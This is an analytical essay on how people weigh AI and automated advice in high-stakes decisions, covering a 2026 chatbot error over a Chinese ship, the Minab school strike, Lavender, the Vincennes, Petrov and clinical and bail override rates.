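Records of real decisions are useful because they show what people do when the consequences are permanent, and no experiment can let an officer bomb a real building on an AI's mistaken advice. But many of these records come from anonymous officials or unpublished inquiries, and few include how confident the AI's output seemed.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

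In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives this sequence, based on CNN's account:

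1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
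4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped.

Some of these steps are better sourced than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a CNN passage in which four sources describe the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them mention the boarding party. One of those two and another source mention the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions.

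Doubt could have disappeared at two points, when the analyst used the chatbot and when the analysis was formatted as a report. The chatbot may have stated its conclusion without caveats, or the analyst may have left them out. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's account doesn't show exactly how the analyst used AI. The familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The laboratory experiments on polished answers never tested a standard report layout, so this incident is some of the best evidence that layout matters, although it is only one case.

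Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, better than it fits the commanders. Officials apparently learned that AI had helped to write the report only when they examined it, so until then the commanders were trusting what they took to be a colleague's work. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might have helped the analyst, but not a commander who didn't know a chatbot was involved.

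A careless analyst could have caused the same trouble without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on uncertainty about their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

The commanders' mistake was waiting so long to ask the analyst for the evidence. Asking would have taken very little effort, while a clash with China might have been impossible to undo. The published accounts don't suggest that the commanders lowered their decision threshold. If they believed the report, boarding the ship may have seemed justified even at a fairly modest probability that it carried nuclear weapons parts, given the harm those parts could lead to.

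*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that CNN's sources also described comparable earlier errors and warned that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies targets. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three senators have since asked for investigations into the ship incident, the bombing of a school in Iran, and any similar failures that the government has not disclosed.

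### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, though other counts are higher. US officials have said in preliminary statements that the United States was responsible, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). But the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the war for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

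The best-supported cause is outdated data. The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found satellite images showing that the watchtowers were gone and the site had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Central Command, which ran the war, received Defense Intelligence Agency coding that still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

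The role of AI is disputed. The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan attacks. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the people who compiled the target list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

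A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, reported that Maven played a larger part. According to people involved in the military's internal review, Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

These accounts are largely compatible. People left a wrong label in a database, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but sped up its use and left fewer chances to verify it. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still have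 relied too heavily on the software.

A recommendation based on a faulty database can seem to confirm the database's error. In a hypothetical case, an officer thinks any site on the military's target list is 90% likely to be a genuine target. Maven then recommends one of these sites, and the officer treats the recommendation as independent evidence, nine times as likely for a genuine target as for a mistaken one. The officer's estimate rises to almost 99%. But if Maven relied on the same list, its recommendation adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 90%. Nobody has reported whether staff at Central Command reasoned this way, or whether Maven showed them any measure of confidence.

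Checking first would also have been unusually valuable in this strike. The building couldn't move and had probably been on a target list for years, so there was probably time to check it. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. That is little work if it could have prevented the deaths of more than 100 children, but the reviewers would have had to look at recent images instead of the same old record.

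The military has since changed Maven and the procedures around it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's official databases. The flags could prevent another Minab, but staff may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that somebody has checked the site.

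### Lavender and the error rate commanders accepted

The best-known accusation that soldiers approved an AI's targets without thinking concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They did this despite evidence, which Keating also notes, that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

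The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Outside investigators have not been able to inspect the system or the approval records, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

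Even if Abraham's sources are right about the 20 seconds, automation bias may not be the explanation. They also said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then authorised officers to use the system's lists widely. On this account, commanders had decided in advance how many mistakes to accept, and an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds may have been following that policy, knowing that about one in ten names was wrong.

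That would be a policy threshold, meaning a decision threshold that an organisation sets for its staff. Training officers to question the AI, or showing them better-calibrated scores, might reduce automation bias, but only the commanders who set the policy could change one that permits strikes despite a known error rate.

An average error rate also hides how low such a threshold is. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people on a list are militants, including 760 of the 800 with the highest scores. Only 140 of the other 200 are then militants. The list is 90% accurate overall, but a commander who authorises strikes on everyone on it has accepted 70% accuracy for those 200. By the treatment threshold formula, this makes sense only if the commander considers killing the wrong person at most 2.3 times as bad as killing a militant is good. One of Abraham's sources said that the army attacked at a lower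 threshold on days when it was short of targets, which suggests that commanders moved the cut-off deliberately.

A policy threshold and automation bias can coexist. Commanders may have trusted the 90% figure long after conditions had changed, and a check that only confirms a target's sex can't catch a male civilian the system has mislabelled. The strike approval experiment with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, but its participants weren't working under orders about how many errors to accept, so it can't show whether automation bias played a role in Gaza.

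### Two decisions against the machine

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the system had worked properly and that stressed crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. O'Connor also notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

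There is no sign that anyone in the crew read the altitude correctly and decided that the computer was wrong, although people often describe them as overriding correct data. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Students in Skitka's flying task made a similar error when they didn't look at their gauges, but here the neglected information came from the automated system. Aegis also gave the captain no overall estimate of how likely the aircraft was to be civilian, and a well-calibrated one might have saved the passengers.

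On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", which makes this one of the few famous incidents with a known confidence estimate. Petrov rightly doubted the alert and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

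Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and the radar operators on the ground saw nothing. Bayes' rule shows why such reasons can outweigh a very confident alert. As an invented example, if the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000, an alert would mean only a 9% chance of a real attack, even if the system never missed one. If just 1 in 20 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while false alarms were usually about that small, the chance falls to roughly 0.5%. Petrov remembered thinking that the odds were about even.

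Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He treated the alert as false, which left time for ground radar to confirm or contradict it. This choice could also have been irreversible, because if the attack had been real, the Soviet Union would have lost some of the little time it had to respond.

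The same arithmetic applies to the Chinese ship. Very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a chatbot that seldom mistakes ordinary cargo for such parts could produce more false identifications than true ones. The more unusual an AI's claim is, the more a person should check it before acting on it, however confident the AI sounds.

### What incidents leave out

Incidents reach the public when something goes badly wrong or nearly does. CNN learned about the ship from four people. If an analyst asks a chatbot about a manifest, gets a correct answer and prevents a needless boarding, no one has a reason to tell the press. Petrov is famous because he correctly dismissed a warning as false, and an officer who did the same with a genuine warning would be remembered very differently.

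Selective reporting can make a helpful system look harmful. Suppose analysts write 10,000 reports with AI and 10,000 without it, and serious errors occur in 20 of the first group and 40 of the second. Journalists investigating AI uncover ten of the 20 AI-assisted errors and none of the others. Readers would see ten AI failures, although AI had halved the number of serious errors. Harm can also go unreported, since the worst military failures may stay secret and a mistaken strike may leave no witnesses investigators can reach.

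Incidents also don't show what people would have done without AI. The Minab school was mislabeled before Maven recommended it as a target, so a slower campaign might have hit the same building a week later, or the extra week might have given somebody time to notice the sports field. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which would have happened.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven was introduced. But commanders, rules and the fighting can also change over the same period, so a comparison over time doesn't by itself show that Maven caused the increase.

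According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. An officer who trusted Maven equally in sun and fog would make many more mistakes in fog, but the figures don't show whether any officer did. They may also be out of date, and they have little bearing on Minab, where the problem was an old label rather than a misread image.

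Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Militaries that don't assess the results of strikes can't tell whether AI is making their decisions better or worse. To find out, they would need to record every recommendation, including those officers rejected, along with its stated confidence, any checks and the result.

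### Acceptance and override rates

Hospital and court records show that people very often reject automated advice. In a 2006 review of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts.

In a 2014 study of about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined whether doctors were right to override them. Doctors overrode 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. If those were typical, doctors rightly dismissed about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 25. The software was giving too many needless warnings, and doctors were also missing useful ones. These alerts warn against prescribing, so overriding one usually means going ahead with a prescription that may do permanent harm.

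Bail judges also seem to override algorithms too readily. In a paper separate from their work on elections, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The rest did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Banning overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

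Call workers at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that workers were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

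The call workers didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit other information, such as what the caller had told them and the family's records. This supports the idea that people resist confident errors better when they have their own evidence. Staff who approve a strike from a list of recommendations may have no such evidence.

Evidence from real use of chatbots is more limited. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, reported on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI that reviewed their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal for how serious a problem it had found. Reviewers judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The AI mostly interrupted clinicians only when it found a reason to look again, and it didn't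 tell them to go ahead with a treatment. This may have helped to preserve their own judgement.

In a randomized trial of a chatbot in real consultations, researchers found no detectable change in physicians' notes. This is mildly reassuring, because heavy reliance on the chatbot would probably have changed the notes. But physicians who skip a test because a chatbot's answer sounded confident may not record considering it. Routine consultations also involve few irreversible decisions, so even a large trial could miss an effect that appears only when a physician is deciding whether to operate.
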